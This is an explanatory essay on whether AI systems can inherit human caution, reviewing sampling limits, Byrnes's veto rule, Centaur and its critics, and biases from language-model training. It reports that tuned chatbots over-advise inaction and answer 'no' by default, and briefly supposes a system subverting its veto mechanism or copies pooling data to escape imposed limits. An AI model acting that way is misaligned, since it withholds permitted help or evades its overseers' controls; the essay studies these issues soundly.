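| Outcomes imagined | Chance of thinking of the accident, ordinary sampling | Chance of thinking of the accident, over-sampling | Average estimate of its probability, over-sampling |
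|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 2% | 75% | 26% |
| 10 | 10% | 99.9% | 1.4% |

If a system samples only one or two possible outcomes, an engineer can't copy the caution without the error. Removing the over-sampling would eliminate the exaggeration, but the sample would then almost never include the accident. With ten outcomes, the sample nearly always includes the accident, and the system also estimates its probability fairly well. Lieder and colleagues derive a similar general result, in which the exaggeration grows as outcomes become more extreme and shrinks as the number of sampled outcomes rises. Selective copying could therefore work here if the machine keeps the over-sampling and has enough computation to correct for it.

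To see whether people exaggerate in this way, the researchers asked participants how many American adults had experienced various events in 2015, from headaches to murder, and how extreme each event was. Excluding inattentive participants left 78. People overestimated the frequency of extreme events more than mundane ones, with a rank correlation of 0.46 between extremity and overestimation. They overestimated murder by a factor of 159 and suicide by a factor of 9, but they were roughly right about serious injury and illness, which they also rated as very extreme.

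Murder is also much rarer than headaches, and people might overestimate rare events simply because they are rare. Gambling experiments by Ludvig and colleagues avoid this problem because the good and bad outcomes of each gamble were equally likely. People still gave more weight to the extreme outcomes.

Over-sampling applies to large gains as much as to large losses. In an example from Lieder and colleagues, a person can take a certain $1 or a ticket that wins $99 one time in ten and otherwise loses $1. Under their model, the win comes to mind about 86% of the time, which makes the ticket look attractive. This ticket is a good bet, but the same habit would draw a person to a bad one if the jackpot were big enough. A machine that copied the habit would focus on high stakes, which isn't the same as being cautious. An engineer could make it over-sample only losses, but that would depart from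 the human mechanism.

People don't always pay attention to rare disasters either. Mason, Ludvig and colleagues (2023), in *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, had students choose repeatedly between pictures of doors. One door always lost 4 points. Another lost 40 points a tenth of the time and otherwise lost nothing, so the average loss was the same. In the second half of the experiment, students chose the door with the rare large loss 79.1% of the time.

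Mason and colleagues could reproduce this pattern with a model that uses only three remembered results at a time. If a loss happens one time in ten, three random results will leave it out about 73% of the time. When the rare bad result was winning nothing, which is not extreme, another group of students took the risky option 91.3% of the time. Students therefore ignored a rare bad result somewhat less when it was extreme, but they still mostly ignored it.

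Losing 40 points is far less serious than dying, so students might well have been more careful with higher stakes. How people learn about a risk also matters. According to Mason and colleagues, people usually give rare outcomes too much weight when someone describes the odds to them and too little when they learn the odds from experience. An engineer trying to copy human attention to disaster would get opposite results from the two kinds of data. Data from experience would be a particularly bad guide for a machine that has to learn from long records of uneventful operation.

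### Which traits would survive more computation

These examples suggest sorting human traits by their source, which can be a prior, the rule a person uses to choose, or a limit on computation. If an AI system has far more computation than a person, traits that come from limits on computation should fade, while the others can stay.

| Trait | Probable source | With far more computation |
|---|---|---|
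| Expecting a cause to work nearly every time | Prior | Can stay |
| Preferring options that will probably clear a safety threshold | Decision rule | Can stay |
| Withdrawing when recent events have been surprising | Decision rule | Can stay |
| Anchoring on a first guess | Limit | Should fade |
| Exaggerating how common disasters are | Limit | Should fade |
| Overlooking rare losses in one's own experience | Limit | Should fade |
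| Breaking a plan into subgoals | Limit | May disappear |

This is an inference from the theory, and some of the classifications could be wrong. Slow updating, for instance, could come from any of the three sources. The hot stove effect does not come from any of them, because a learner cannot work out what would have happened if it had tried again, however much it computes.

Griffiths argues that AI systems without human limits may lack traits that we associate with human intelligence. In one of his examples, the fastest human solvers of the Rubik's cube take around 50 moves and use subgoals such as completing one side. A computer can solve any cube in at most 20 moves, using an enormous table of shortest paths with little structure that a person could follow. In another, Go experts found some AI systems' moves alien because they could not identify the goal behind them. Subgoals let a supervisor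 check a plan at each stage, so extra computation might remove a trait that helps people catch mistakes.

Human caution may depend partly on the fact that people lose everything they have learned when they die. Griffiths points out that being eaten by a tiger need not be a bad outcome for an intelligent system that can transfer its experience to another copy. Such a system would have less reason to avoid dangers to itself, and any caution it had copied from human fear of injury might not protect the people nearby.

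Experiments on people give the inference some support. In the bus study, one bias shrank as the penalty for taking time fell. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, people sampling from lopsided distributions drew rare numbers too often, but both this error and the errors in their estimates of the average were smaller when they could draw 20 numbers instead of 10. *The role of information search and its influence on risk preferences* reports that most people who underweighted rare events had looked at fewer outcomes than the typical participant. This last finding is only a correlation, and impatient people might differ from patient ones in other ways.

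These experiments vary how much one kind of mind thinks or sees, so they are a limited guide to a machine with a million times more computation. A direct test would run the same AI system with several amounts of computation and measure each trait at every level. If anchoring did not shrink as computation increased, it must have come from something other than limited computation, such as the human answers the system trained on.

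The test would also need to record how the system uses its computation. If the system imagines ten outcomes for each plan by ordinary sampling, a plan with a 1% chance of an accident will look perfectly safe about 90% of the time. If it uses extra computation to compare a thousand plans instead of ten, it will find more dangerous plans that look safe, and it may choose one of them if they have higher predicted rewards. Using the extra computation to imagine more outcomes for each plan would instead make the system safer.

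Removing the human tendency to overestimate rare accidents can also be harmful when the system's beliefs are wrong. Suppose a system puts the chance of an accident at 1%, but after a distribution shift the real chance is 5%. A system that exaggerated the 1% might have been careful enough by luck, but one that calculated perfectly from it would not be. An engineer who removes the human error should therefore add a deliberate safety margin.

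### Giving every part of a plan a veto

An engineer could change the decision rule instead of relying on limits to produce caution. One option is the worst-piece rule that Byrnes describes in *Conservatism in neocortex-like AGIs*. He argues that the brain can't have a stored reward prediction for a whole plan, such as putting on a particular sock in a particular place with a particular song in mind, because nobody has done exactly that before. The brain only has predictions for the familiar pieces.

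If a plan has three pieces with predicted rewards of +8, +5 and −6, the minimum is −6, the mean is about 2.3 and the maximum is 8. If doing nothing scores 0, the system rejects the plan only when it scores plans by their minimum. Byrnes would like each piece to have a veto of this kind, so that the system rejects strange ideas that fit some of its values but conflict with others.

There are many possible rules between the minimum and the mean. One of them is

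score = w × minimum + (1 − w) × mean

At w = 0 this is the mean, and at w = 1 it is the minimum. The system rejects the plan above if w exceeds 0.28. If the worst piece were −1 instead of −6, the system would reject the plan only if w exceeded 0.8. A designer who wanted to block the first plan and allow the second could choose any w between 0.28 and 0.8, but other plans would need other values.

Byrnes doesn't know how to set such a threshold. The system has to catch important conflicts without being so sensitive to conflicts that it can't do anything. Long plans make this harder under the minimum rule. If each harmless piece has a 2% chance of getting a negative prediction by mistake, the system will wrongly reject 18% of ten-piece plans and 87% of hundred-piece plans.

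Byrnes also wants "do nothing" to be acceptable whenever every plan is unpalatable. A commenter asked whether the system could instead keep its options open, gather information and talk to others, since doing nothing may sometimes be clearly worse. Byrnes replied that he was mainly thinking of a system its operators did not yet trust. He agreed that freezing forever is a bad strategy for people and would eventually be a bad one for machines. A system running a power station or performing surgery may not have a harmless way to stop.

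As another possibility, he suggests pausing the system when it detects a conflict. Engineers would suppress one side and see what the system thinks, then do the same with the other. They would keep the result they prefer and train the system to remember it. This would avoid automatic paralysis, but it needs reliable tools for reading the system's thoughts, and people with enough time to use them.

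The veto could also inherit a human error. Byrnes speculates that when people imagine something good together with something bad, each changes how they feel about the other. In his example, imagining Hitler being kind to his dog makes Hitler seem slightly better and dog lovers slightly worse. If a machine worked like this, thinking repeatedly about an attractive plan might raise the prediction for its worst part from −6 to above zero and remove the veto without any new evidence. Byrnes thinks his proposal should still work in such a system but isn't certain, and he calls this part of his account half-baked speculation.

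A piece that the system has no reason to dislike can't trigger a veto, so the rule offers little protection from a danger nobody has met before. Byrnes also warns that a system aware of the mechanism might try to subvert it. He tentatively suggests ensuring that the system keeps a positive reward prediction for the idea of having the mechanism, though he doesn't quite know how.

### Building in human biases and limits

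Fabi and Hagendorff (2022) argue in *Why we need biased AI* that certain human biases could help machine learning systems make accurate decisions in complex and changing environments. This part of their argument is mainly about performance rather than caution.

Fabi and Hagendorff's argument relies on a trade-off between two kinds of error. A very simple model may be consistently wrong because the world is more complicated than the model allows. A very flexible model can fit its training data closely, but it may also fit noise that won't recur in new data. When data are scarce or the future differs from the past, a simple rule that ignores most of the information can therefore predict better than a flexible model. They cite Google Flu Trends, which used 45 variables drawn from 50 million search queries and still did worse than a simple rule based on recent cases.

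They also cite a spam filter by Taniguchi and colleagues with two built-in human biases. One is assuming that "if a, then b" also means "if b, then a". The other is assuming that a thing with one name can't have another. The filter outperformed existing algorithms on small, unbalanced sets of messages. In *BIASeD*, Gulati, Lozano and colleagues (2022) cite the same work to support a wider programme on human biases in AI, which aims at faster learning and better collaboration with people.

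Faster learning from small datasets is a benefit, but the first of these biases could be dangerous outside a spam filter. Suppose an AI system learns that a green light was on whenever a machine was safe to open. If it concludes that the machine is safe whenever the light is green, it may open the machine when it is unsafe.

Fabi and Hagendorff accept that a heuristic is accurate only relative to its environment, and they doubt that human biases would help a system with nearly unlimited computation and a stable task. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to get safety from such biases, because heuristics often no longer fit the unfamiliar situations that call for caution.

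Fabi and Hagendorff describe a neural network that learned to classify chest X-rays by detecting a metal token that one hospital placed on its scans. The network failed completely on images from another hospital. They compare its reliance on the token to the useful heuristics that animals base on a single cue, and consider the network well adapted to the first hospital. That may be true, but a patient at the second hospital would get a bad diagnosis from a system with no visible sign of trouble.

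Trazzi and Yampolskiy want to impose human limits on AI systems for safety. A slower machine with less memory would presumably be easier for people to supervise and less able to carry out an elaborate harmful plan. But these limits would also make the system worse at being cautious. In the accident example, a machine limited to two imagined outcomes would fail to imagine the accident a quarter of the time even with over-sampling, and 98% of the time without it. So it matters a great deal which abilities engineers limit. Restricting how many plans a system can carry out seems safer than restricting how carefully it can examine each one.

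An imposed limit is also easier to remove than a human one. People can't choose to have larger brains, but a company can rent more computers, and it has a reason to do so if a competitor's system is faster. Copies of a system may also get around the limit by sharing data directly. If a thousand copies each imagine ten outcomes and pool the results, together they have imagined ten thousand. To keep such a system within human limits, engineers would have to restrict the number of copies and the data they share, as well as the speed of each copy.

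## Models trained on human choices and judgements

An engineer can try to copy a human trait without knowing whether it comes from a prior, a decision rule or a limit on computation, by training a network to predict what people do. This kind of network, called a behaviour-fitted model, needs no hand-written theory of how people choose. Mineault and colleagues plan to include one in their system. Such a model might learn something like the process that makes a person hold back from a risk, or it might learn only that people in the records held back at certain points. In the second case, nothing it learned would make it hold back anywhere else.

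### Why the training copies mistakes

The model reads a description of a task and everything a person has done in it so far, then assigns a probability to each possible next response. Training adjusts the model to reduce its average loss, where the loss on one response is

loss = −log(probability the model gave to what the person actually did)

The correct answer doesn't appear in this formula. Suppose 70% of people give the same wrong answer to a question and the other 30% answer correctly. A model that gives the wrong answer a probability of 70% and the right answer 30% has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 99% and the wrong answer 1% has an average loss of 3.23. Training therefore pushes the model towards making the mistake as often as people do.

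The loss also counts every response equally, which is a problem if only rare responses show caution. Suppose an operator presses "continue" 99 times and then presses "stop" because of an alarm. A model that ignores the alarm and always gives "stop" a probability of 1% has an average loss of 0.056. A model that responds to the alarm and gives the operator's choice a probability of 99% every time has a loss of 0.010. Guessing between the two buttons gives a loss of 0.69, so both models look excellent by comparison. A researcher comparing only averages could easily miss that one of them ignores the alarm.

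### Centaur

The best-known model fitted to human behaviour is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues describe in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They first assembled Psych-101, a dataset of 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices, and rewrote each experiment as text. A typical record describes two slot machines, then lists each choice and the points won or lost. The dataset also covers lotteries, memory tests and two standard tests of risk-taking, the balloon analogue risk task and the Columbia card task.

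The researchers then trained Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, on these records. Training took one pass through the data, about five days on a single graphics processor, and only people's responses counted towards the loss. The researchers left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added 0.15% as many new ones, so some of Centaur's resemblance to people could come from the ordinary text that Llama had already learned from.

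Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest. They also tested it on experiments that differed from the training data. The table gives the average loss, so lower numbers are better.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised cognitive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
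| Three options in a game that had two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning, which the training data left out | 1.65 | 1.92 | None available |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave what the person did a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. Centaur beat those models in all but one experiment. In logical reasoning its typical probability was only 19%, though still better than Llama's 15%. The training data included other games with more than three options, so the three-option test differed less from that data than it may sound.

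The researchers also looked for signs of a shared process. People tend to respond more slowly when they are less certain, and a statistical model based on Centaur's uncertainty accounted for 87% of the variation in their response times, compared with 75% for Llama's uncertainty and 77% for that of the specialised models. Centaur's internal activity was also better than Llama's at predicting brain scans of 94 people playing a decision game. In scans of five people reading sentences, however, the extra training raised the correlation by only 0.007. These results suggest some overlap between Centaur and people, but a system can be uncertain about the same choices as people for different reasons.

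### Predicting a person and acting like one

A model can predict people well and still act unlike them. Suppose a player uses one slot machine for 52 plays, notices that it has stopped paying and uses another for the remaining 48. A model that always predicts a repeat of the last choice is right on 98 of the 99 plays after the first. If the same model plays by itself, it will never change machines.

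In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) tested how well Centaur predicts a player's choices and how it plays by itself. For the second test, they fed Centaur's own choices and their results back to it. In one game, the first machine paid out on 80% of plays and the second on 20%, and the researchers swapped the odds after 50 plays. Centaur predicted a simulated learner's choices in this game better than Llama did. When each model played alone, Centaur responded less to the swap than Llama did, and in some runs it never left the machine that had stopped paying well.

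In the next game, players made four forced choices between two machines, then either one free choice or six. People explore more when they have six choices left. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur did not reproduce this effect, although it had been trained on the same kind of game and predicted people's choices about as well as a specialised model.

This is hard to reconcile with the original paper. Binz and colleagues also let Centaur play this game alone, and report that it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. Its average reward was 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. A player can earn a human-like score without exploring more when more plays remain, so the two teams may have measured different things. Running both analyses on the same simulated games would settle this. A simple mistake in operating Centaur seems a less likely explanation, because Binz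 advised the critics on how to use and evaluate it.

A third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Centaur's training data. Players must work out from feedback whether to sort cards by colour, shape or number, and the rule changes without warning. Centaur kept following the old rule far more often than people do, and it also abandoned correct rules more often. Together, these errors would be alarming in an AI system that people had to supervise, because it might carry on after conditions had changed and also drop a safe procedure that still worked.

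### What Centaur pays attention to

Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in people's earlier choices. Centaur outperformed specialised models even when the researchers removed the task, but in other tasks it did worse than those models without the choice history.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, made more drastic changes to the four tasks in which Centaur had performed best. They deleted the instructions, replaced them with an order to choose J every time, or deleted everything except the list of past choices. Centaur still predicted people better than the specialised models did in all four tasks when the instructions were deleted or replaced, and in two when it had only the list of choices.

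The result with missing instructions is weaker evidence against Centaur than it sounds, because the remaining text still reveals much about the task. For example, the text of one task still shows that a player rejected a tree, received nothing and would have gained 50 points by accepting it. The result with only past choices is better evidence that Centaur uses a shortcut. But Centaur was significantly more accurate with the original text than with any of the altered versions, so it must use some of the other information.

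*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) states the disagreement precisely by dividing what the model reads into four parts:

P(next choice | instructions, stimuli, feedback, past choices)

Under the strongest version of the shortcut hypothesis, past choices contain all the available information about the next one, so the other three parts of the text add nothing. Under a milder version, the model uses the text's layout to find each choice but does not use the meaning of the statements about stimuli and feedback. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* (2026) tests both versions by removing or masking parts of the text in 32 experiments. The answer may vary by task, since the paper cites work by Oh and Gobet in which models of this kind used different information in different tasks.

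A good model of people should include their habits, so relying on past choices isn't always a mistake. Someone who has refused nine gambles will probably refuse the tenth. *Better Behavioral Prediction, More Faithful Model Ablations?* also cites a 2005 study by Lau and Glimcher in which past rewards and past choices together described behaviour.

A machine acting on its own, however, has no person's earlier choices to predict from. Suppose half the people in the records always refuse a dangerous option and half always accept it. The best prediction for a new person is a 50% chance of accepting the first time, and then the same choice every time after that. A system that acted on these predictions would make its first choice at random, then be consistently cautious or consistently reckless regardless of the danger.

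Binz and colleagues count it as a success that Centaur reproduces the full range of strategies people use in one decision game, rather than those of an average person. This is a good result for psychology, but if someone deployed a thousand copies of such a system, some would behave like the most reckless participants.

A system that is insensitive to instructions is also dangerous, because a warning is often a single sentence. People who read that pressing the wrong button will destroy a machine usually slow down, even after many safe presses. A system that mostly continues the pattern of earlier choices might press the button again.

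### Human performance without human limits

Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) object in *Centaur: A model without a theory* that Centaur has none of the basic limits of human cognition, such as those on short-term memory. According to Peters's summary of the criticism in *Large-scale models* (2025), a University of Edinburgh lecture, Centaur predicted people's answers well in memory tests with lists of a certain length. But it could also remember lists of up to 64 items perfectly, and it tended to recall either all of a list or none of it, which people don't do.

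This fits the distinction between traits that come from a limit and those that come from a prior or a decision rule. Centaur doesn't need to acquire a small memory to learn from the records that people often fail on a certain kind of list, and outside the range of the records it relies on Llama's abilities. If some human caution depends on a limit, such as needing time to think before an irreversible step, a behaviour-fitted model could reproduce the pauses in familiar tasks and lose them in new ones. Science (2025) reported that critics also pointed to Centaur's superhuman reaction times. This doesn't contradict the result on response times, which only shows that people are slower on choices where Centaur's predictions are less certain.

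*Not Even Wrong* (2025) also argues that Centaur proposes no cognitive mechanism and so can't lead to a unified theory of cognition in its present form. Binz and colleagues describe turning Centaur into such a theory as the next step, and they give one example of how it might help. In an experiment where people chose between two products rated by four experts, another language model generated the hypothesis that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the best expert to break ties. Centaur predicted many choices that this rule got wrong, in which people had followed a better expert against the majority. The researchers then replaced the rule with a weighted average of the two strategies, which improved the score from 181.7 to 71.7 on a measure where lower is better. Centaur scored 72.5.

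The final rule is short enough to read, so an engineer could see what it would do in an untested case and change a weight that seemed dangerous. This may be the most promising use of behaviour-fitted models for selective copying, and it does not require anyone to trust Centaur's own behaviour. However, choosing between two products is much simpler than deciding whether an unfamiliar action is safe.

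### Comparing today's models with people

Most AI systems have had no special training on psychology experiments. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 such language models with people in 258 experiments from 100 papers. The experiments cover everyday judgements, such as what caused an accident, who is to blame and what another person wants. Many have no objectively correct answer. *CogGym* converted each experiment into a standard format that can produce both a web page for people and a matching prompt for a model.

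The R² for each experiment is the squared correlation between people's average answers and a model's. An R² of 1 means the two sets of averages rise and fall together perfectly.

| Type of experiment | Best model | One half of the people compared with the other half |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger and newer models, up to those released in April 2026, matched people better. But they improved much more slowly on these tasks than on tests of mathematics, science and coding, which gives proponents of human-like AI some reason to think that human-like judgement needs separate work.

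A high R² would not guarantee human-like caution. Suppose people rate the danger of four actions as 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a model rates them 1, 2, 3 and 4. The R² is 1, but a system that refuses any action rated 5 or above would refuse two of them using the human ratings and none using the model's. Wu and colleagues also measure how far the distribution of a model's answers differs from that of people's, which would detect this problem. They found that a model asked the same question repeatedly gives nearly the same answer each time, so it shows little of the disagreement found among people.

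In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model can carry one person's way of thinking into a new subject. They collected papers by 217 AI researchers and had models write the reasoning for each researcher's most recent topic. Another model scored the results from 1 to 5. The table shows two of the scores. "Premises" measures whether the model frames a problem as the researcher would, and "avoidance" measures whether it avoids approaches the researcher has criticised.

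| Material given to the model | Llama 3.1, premises | Llama 3.1, avoidance | Qwen 3, premises | Qwen 3, avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 3.20 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Other researchers' work | 2.74 | 3.09 | 3.28 | 3.60 |
| The researcher's work on earlier topics | 3.02 | 3.32 | 3.51 | 3.83 |
| The researcher's work on the same topic | 3.55 | 3.82 | 4.07 | 4.17 |

Giving the models work on the same topic helped a lot, probably because they could borrow its content. Compared with giving them nothing, work on earlier topics did not help them frame problems, but it improved avoidance by 0.12 points for Llama and 0.21 for Qwen. A person's dislikes may therefore transfer slightly better than their way of framing problems. This is weak evidence that models can copy human caution, because the gains are small, a language model judged the results, and avoiding a research method is very different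 from avoiding harm.

### Errors that researchers put in on purpose

A network can also acquire human errors along with the human ability to interpret new combinations of words. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, taught people a small invented language. Some of its words stood for coloured circles, and others for operations such as repeating a circle or reversing the order of two phrases. After a few examples, people interpreted new combinations correctly about 81% of the time. They also made characteristic mistakes, such as translating every word into exactly one circle, or keeping the circles in word order when the rule reversed them.

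The researchers then trained a network on many invented languages in which the same words had different meanings. It learned to interpret new combinations of words about as accurately as people, and it made the same kinds of mistakes.

Lake and Baroni deliberately put human mistakes into some of the practice answers because they wanted the network to resemble people. They also trained a version on correct answers only, which learned to combine words but was worse at predicting human responses. In this case, the ability to combine words didn't depend on the mistakes, so engineers could leave the mistakes out. They could do so because psychologists had already identified the errors and could write them as rules, which nobody has done for most human behaviour.

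The network failed on standard tests that required longer answers or new sentence structures, since it had not practised those kinds of generalisation. Later work has extended the method without removing this dependence on practice. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used it to train a small network to combine movements and colour changes on a grid, and the network outperformed several much larger language models of the time. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, Woydt, Willig and colleagues (2025) argue that such networks succeed only under a very narrow definition of the task and still lack the human ability to combine ideas systematically. The safety concern is that a network that had practised being careful in many invented situations might be careful only in situations built in the same way.

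### Copying what people treat as similar

Engineers can train a model to match people's sense of which things are alike, instead of copying their responses. Researchers call the degree of agreement between the model and people representational alignment. They often measure it by asking people which of three objects, such as a fox, a wolf and a kettle, is the odd one out, and comparing their answers with the model's. The model's answer depends on how close its internal representations of the objects are to one another.

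Grouping actions as people do could make learning much safer. Suppose 10 of 100 available actions are harmful, and people would recognise all 10 as the same kind of action. A learner that groups them the same way can try one, see the harm and avoid the other nine, while a learner that groups actions by the length of their descriptions may have to try all 10.

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) had learning algorithms repeatedly choose among actions described in words, with rewards based on how people had judged those actions. The algorithms used different measures of similarity to generalise from one action to another. Those whose measures were closer to human judgements of similarity learned people's values faster and chose fewer harmful actions while learning. This held for ten aspects of human values, including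 fairness and honesty.

This experiment is unusually relevant because it measures the harm a learner does while it is still learning, which few experiments on human-like AI do. But it used only descriptions of actions, and the learners received feedback on every choice. In the real world, feedback about harm may come late or never. A learner that shares people's sense of similarity would also share their mistakes when an unfamiliar danger seems similar to something harmless.

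Making a very unhuman model slightly more human-like could make it worse at learning from a few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, compared 491 computer vision models and found that those that agreed with people most and those that agreed least both learned better from a few examples than the models in between. The most human-like models also performed better under changed conditions and on natural images that tend to fool classifiers. The researchers conclude that human-like representations are often sufficient for these benefits but not necessary. The comparison can't establish that alignment caused the benefits, since the models also differed in design and training.

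Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence of causation in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, because they changed the alignment of existing models. They trained a "teacher" model to imitate human similarity judgements, used it to judge a much larger set of images, and trained several vision models on the results. These models then agreed with people more on both fine distinctions, such as those between dog breeds, and broad ones, such as that between animals and vehicles. The models also generalised better and were more robust to distribution shift.

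The retrained models' uncertainty also matched people's more closely. This could support caution, since a system that is unsure about the same cases as a person can ask for help when the person would expect it to. But the models only classified or compared images. A system can assign high uncertainty to an image and still act on its best guess, so it also needs a cautious decision rule.

### A decisive test of inherited caution

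The comparison between systems trained on cautious and bold players could become a decisive test if researchers let the systems act and measured harm separately from reward. They could start by having many people play games in which some actions cause serious losses, then use the players' behaviour to divide them into cautious and bold groups. They would train several copies of one language model on the cautious players' records and several on the bold players' records, with the same games and the same amount of data, and keep a third set of copies with no such training. Psych-101 might supply some of the records, but it has little information about participants' age or personality, and most participants come from rich Western countries.

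Each copy would then play new games with no human choices to continue. The new games should use different stories, buttons and layouts, and some should be identical to each other except for a one-sentence warning. If the copies trained on cautious players do less harm than the others, and respond more strongly to the warning, they have learned something more general than a sequence of choices. The researchers would also need to check that these copies still earn a reasonable reward.

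Researchers would need nearly 600 games per group to distinguish a 2% rate of serious harm from a 5% rate with the usual standard of reliability. They would also need several separately trained copies per group, since one unusual copy could produce the whole difference. They would then train all the copies further on reward alone and record how long any difference in harm lasted.

No study appears to have trained models on cautious and bold people, let them act alone, and compared how often they make harmful choices. Wynn and colleagues counted harmful choices but did not compare learners trained on cautious and bold people. Namazova and colleagues let Centaur act alone, but in games where the worst outcome was a lower score. *Cross-Centaur* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a model can recognise a general trait, because it trains a model to predict what a person will do in one task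 from what they did in another. Even if this worked perfectly for risk-taking, it would show only that the model can tell who is careful. Researchers would still have to let the model make the choices to test whether it is careful itself.

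## Human biases in language models

Developers train a language model on a large body of text and then train it further to be useful. They do not base it on a theory of human cognition or build in priors or decision rules that psychologists have found in people, so language models are a poor test of the plan that Mineault and colleagues propose. They are still useful for studying a narrower question: which human traits a machine picks up from human writing, and which of those traits survive later training.

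### How training can add, remove or exaggerate a bias

The first stage, pretraining, produces a base model, a network that has learned to predict the next word or part of a word in an enormous body of text. A base model can pick up a human bias that affects what people write. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026), in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, give the example of a medical treatment that sounds better with a 90% survival rate than with a 10% mortality rate, although the two figures mean the same thing. Psychologists call this a framing effect. The training text also includes psychology textbooks that explain the mistake, so a base model could learn the correction as well.

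Instruction tuning comes next and trains the network on example requests and good answers. The people who write the answers may introduce their own biases. The examples may also bring out a bias that the base model already had but rarely showed, because a base model often continues a question with more text of the same kind instead of answering it.

Most developers then use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for some answers and not others. Rewards for correct solutions to mathematical and programming problems help produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This training might remove errors, at least in areas where someone can check the answer. Other rewards come from people's ratings of the model's answers, which can turn a slight human preference into a strong one.

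Suppose raters compare two pieces of advice, one to act and one to do nothing, and prefer the second 60% of the time. Developers commonly fit a reward to the ratings so that the difference in reward between two answers is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here it is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. They then train the model to earn reward, with a penalty for moving away from the earlier model. The ideal result of this training is

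odds after training = odds before × exp(difference in reward / penalty weight)

If the earlier model was evenly split and the penalty weight is 0.1, the odds of advising inaction become about 58 to 1. The model then advises doing nothing 98% of the time, although the raters had only a mild preference for that advice. Real training may not go this far, but it shifts the model in the same direction.

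### What pretraining contributes

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tried to separate the effects of pretraining and instruction tuning on biases. They trained each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. Models should have similar biases when they share instructions if the biases come from instruction tuning, or when they share a base model, whichever instructions they received, if the biases come from pretraining.

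The researchers measured 32 biases. They took the tests for 30 of them from *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues, 2024). Each test gives a model two versions of a decision. In the test for anchoring, the model chooses what share of a budget to allocate, and one version adds a question beforehand about whether it intends to allocate more than 74%. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is positive if the added question moves the answer in the direction psychologists expect in people.

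Itzhak and colleagues compared whole sets of biases by grouping the models in different ways and calculating how much closer each model was to its own group than to the other. A value of 1 would mean two tight groups far apart, and 0 would mean no grouping.

| Models grouped by | Using one score per bias | Using one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| Instructions | 0.028 | 0.034 |
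| Base model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The base model mattered more than the instructions, and the same pattern appeared in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had trained. But all the values are close to zero, so models with the same base still differed a good deal. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture and size as well as in training text, so although the experiment attributes much of the pattern to the base model, it can't show that human writing was the cause.

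Instruction tuning still had a large effect on how strongly the biases appeared. Belief bias is the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. On valid arguments, OLMo's belief bias score went from 0.04 before instruction tuning to −0.32 afterwards, while T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instructions, most models based on OLMo stayed negative and most based on T5 stayed positive. Pretraining seems to have given each model a disposition, the reverse of the human one in OLMo's case, that was barely measurable until instruction tuning brought it out.

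Chance also affected the results. For some biases, one random seed gave a score near zero and another gave a much higher one. A bias measured in a single trained model may therefore be due to chance in that training run rather than to the training data.

### Advice to do nothing

People often judge harmful actions more harshly than equally harmful inaction, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) reports that language models show this bias more strongly than people do.

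*New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four studies. The first gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to 285 Americans and to GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. In the dilemmas, the models endorsed doing nothing more often than people did, even when acting might have helped more people. The second study, with 474 new participants, reworded the dilemmas in logically equivalent ways, and the third used everyday problems from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models' preference for inaction appeared in both.

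According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time in questions about helping others, whether or not it required them to act. The language models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant doing nothing.

The models also tended to answer "no" regardless of what "no" meant. Asking whether it is wrong not to do something, instead of whether it is wrong to do it, changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. 404 Media reports changes of 9.8 to 33.7 points for the models. This bias hardly exists in people, so the models can't have acquired it simply by imitating how people decide.

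In the fourth study, Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases strongly. The base model and Centaur, a version trained on people's choices in psychology experiments, showed neither. Maier attributes the biases to the effort to make the model behave as the company and its users thought a good chatbot should.

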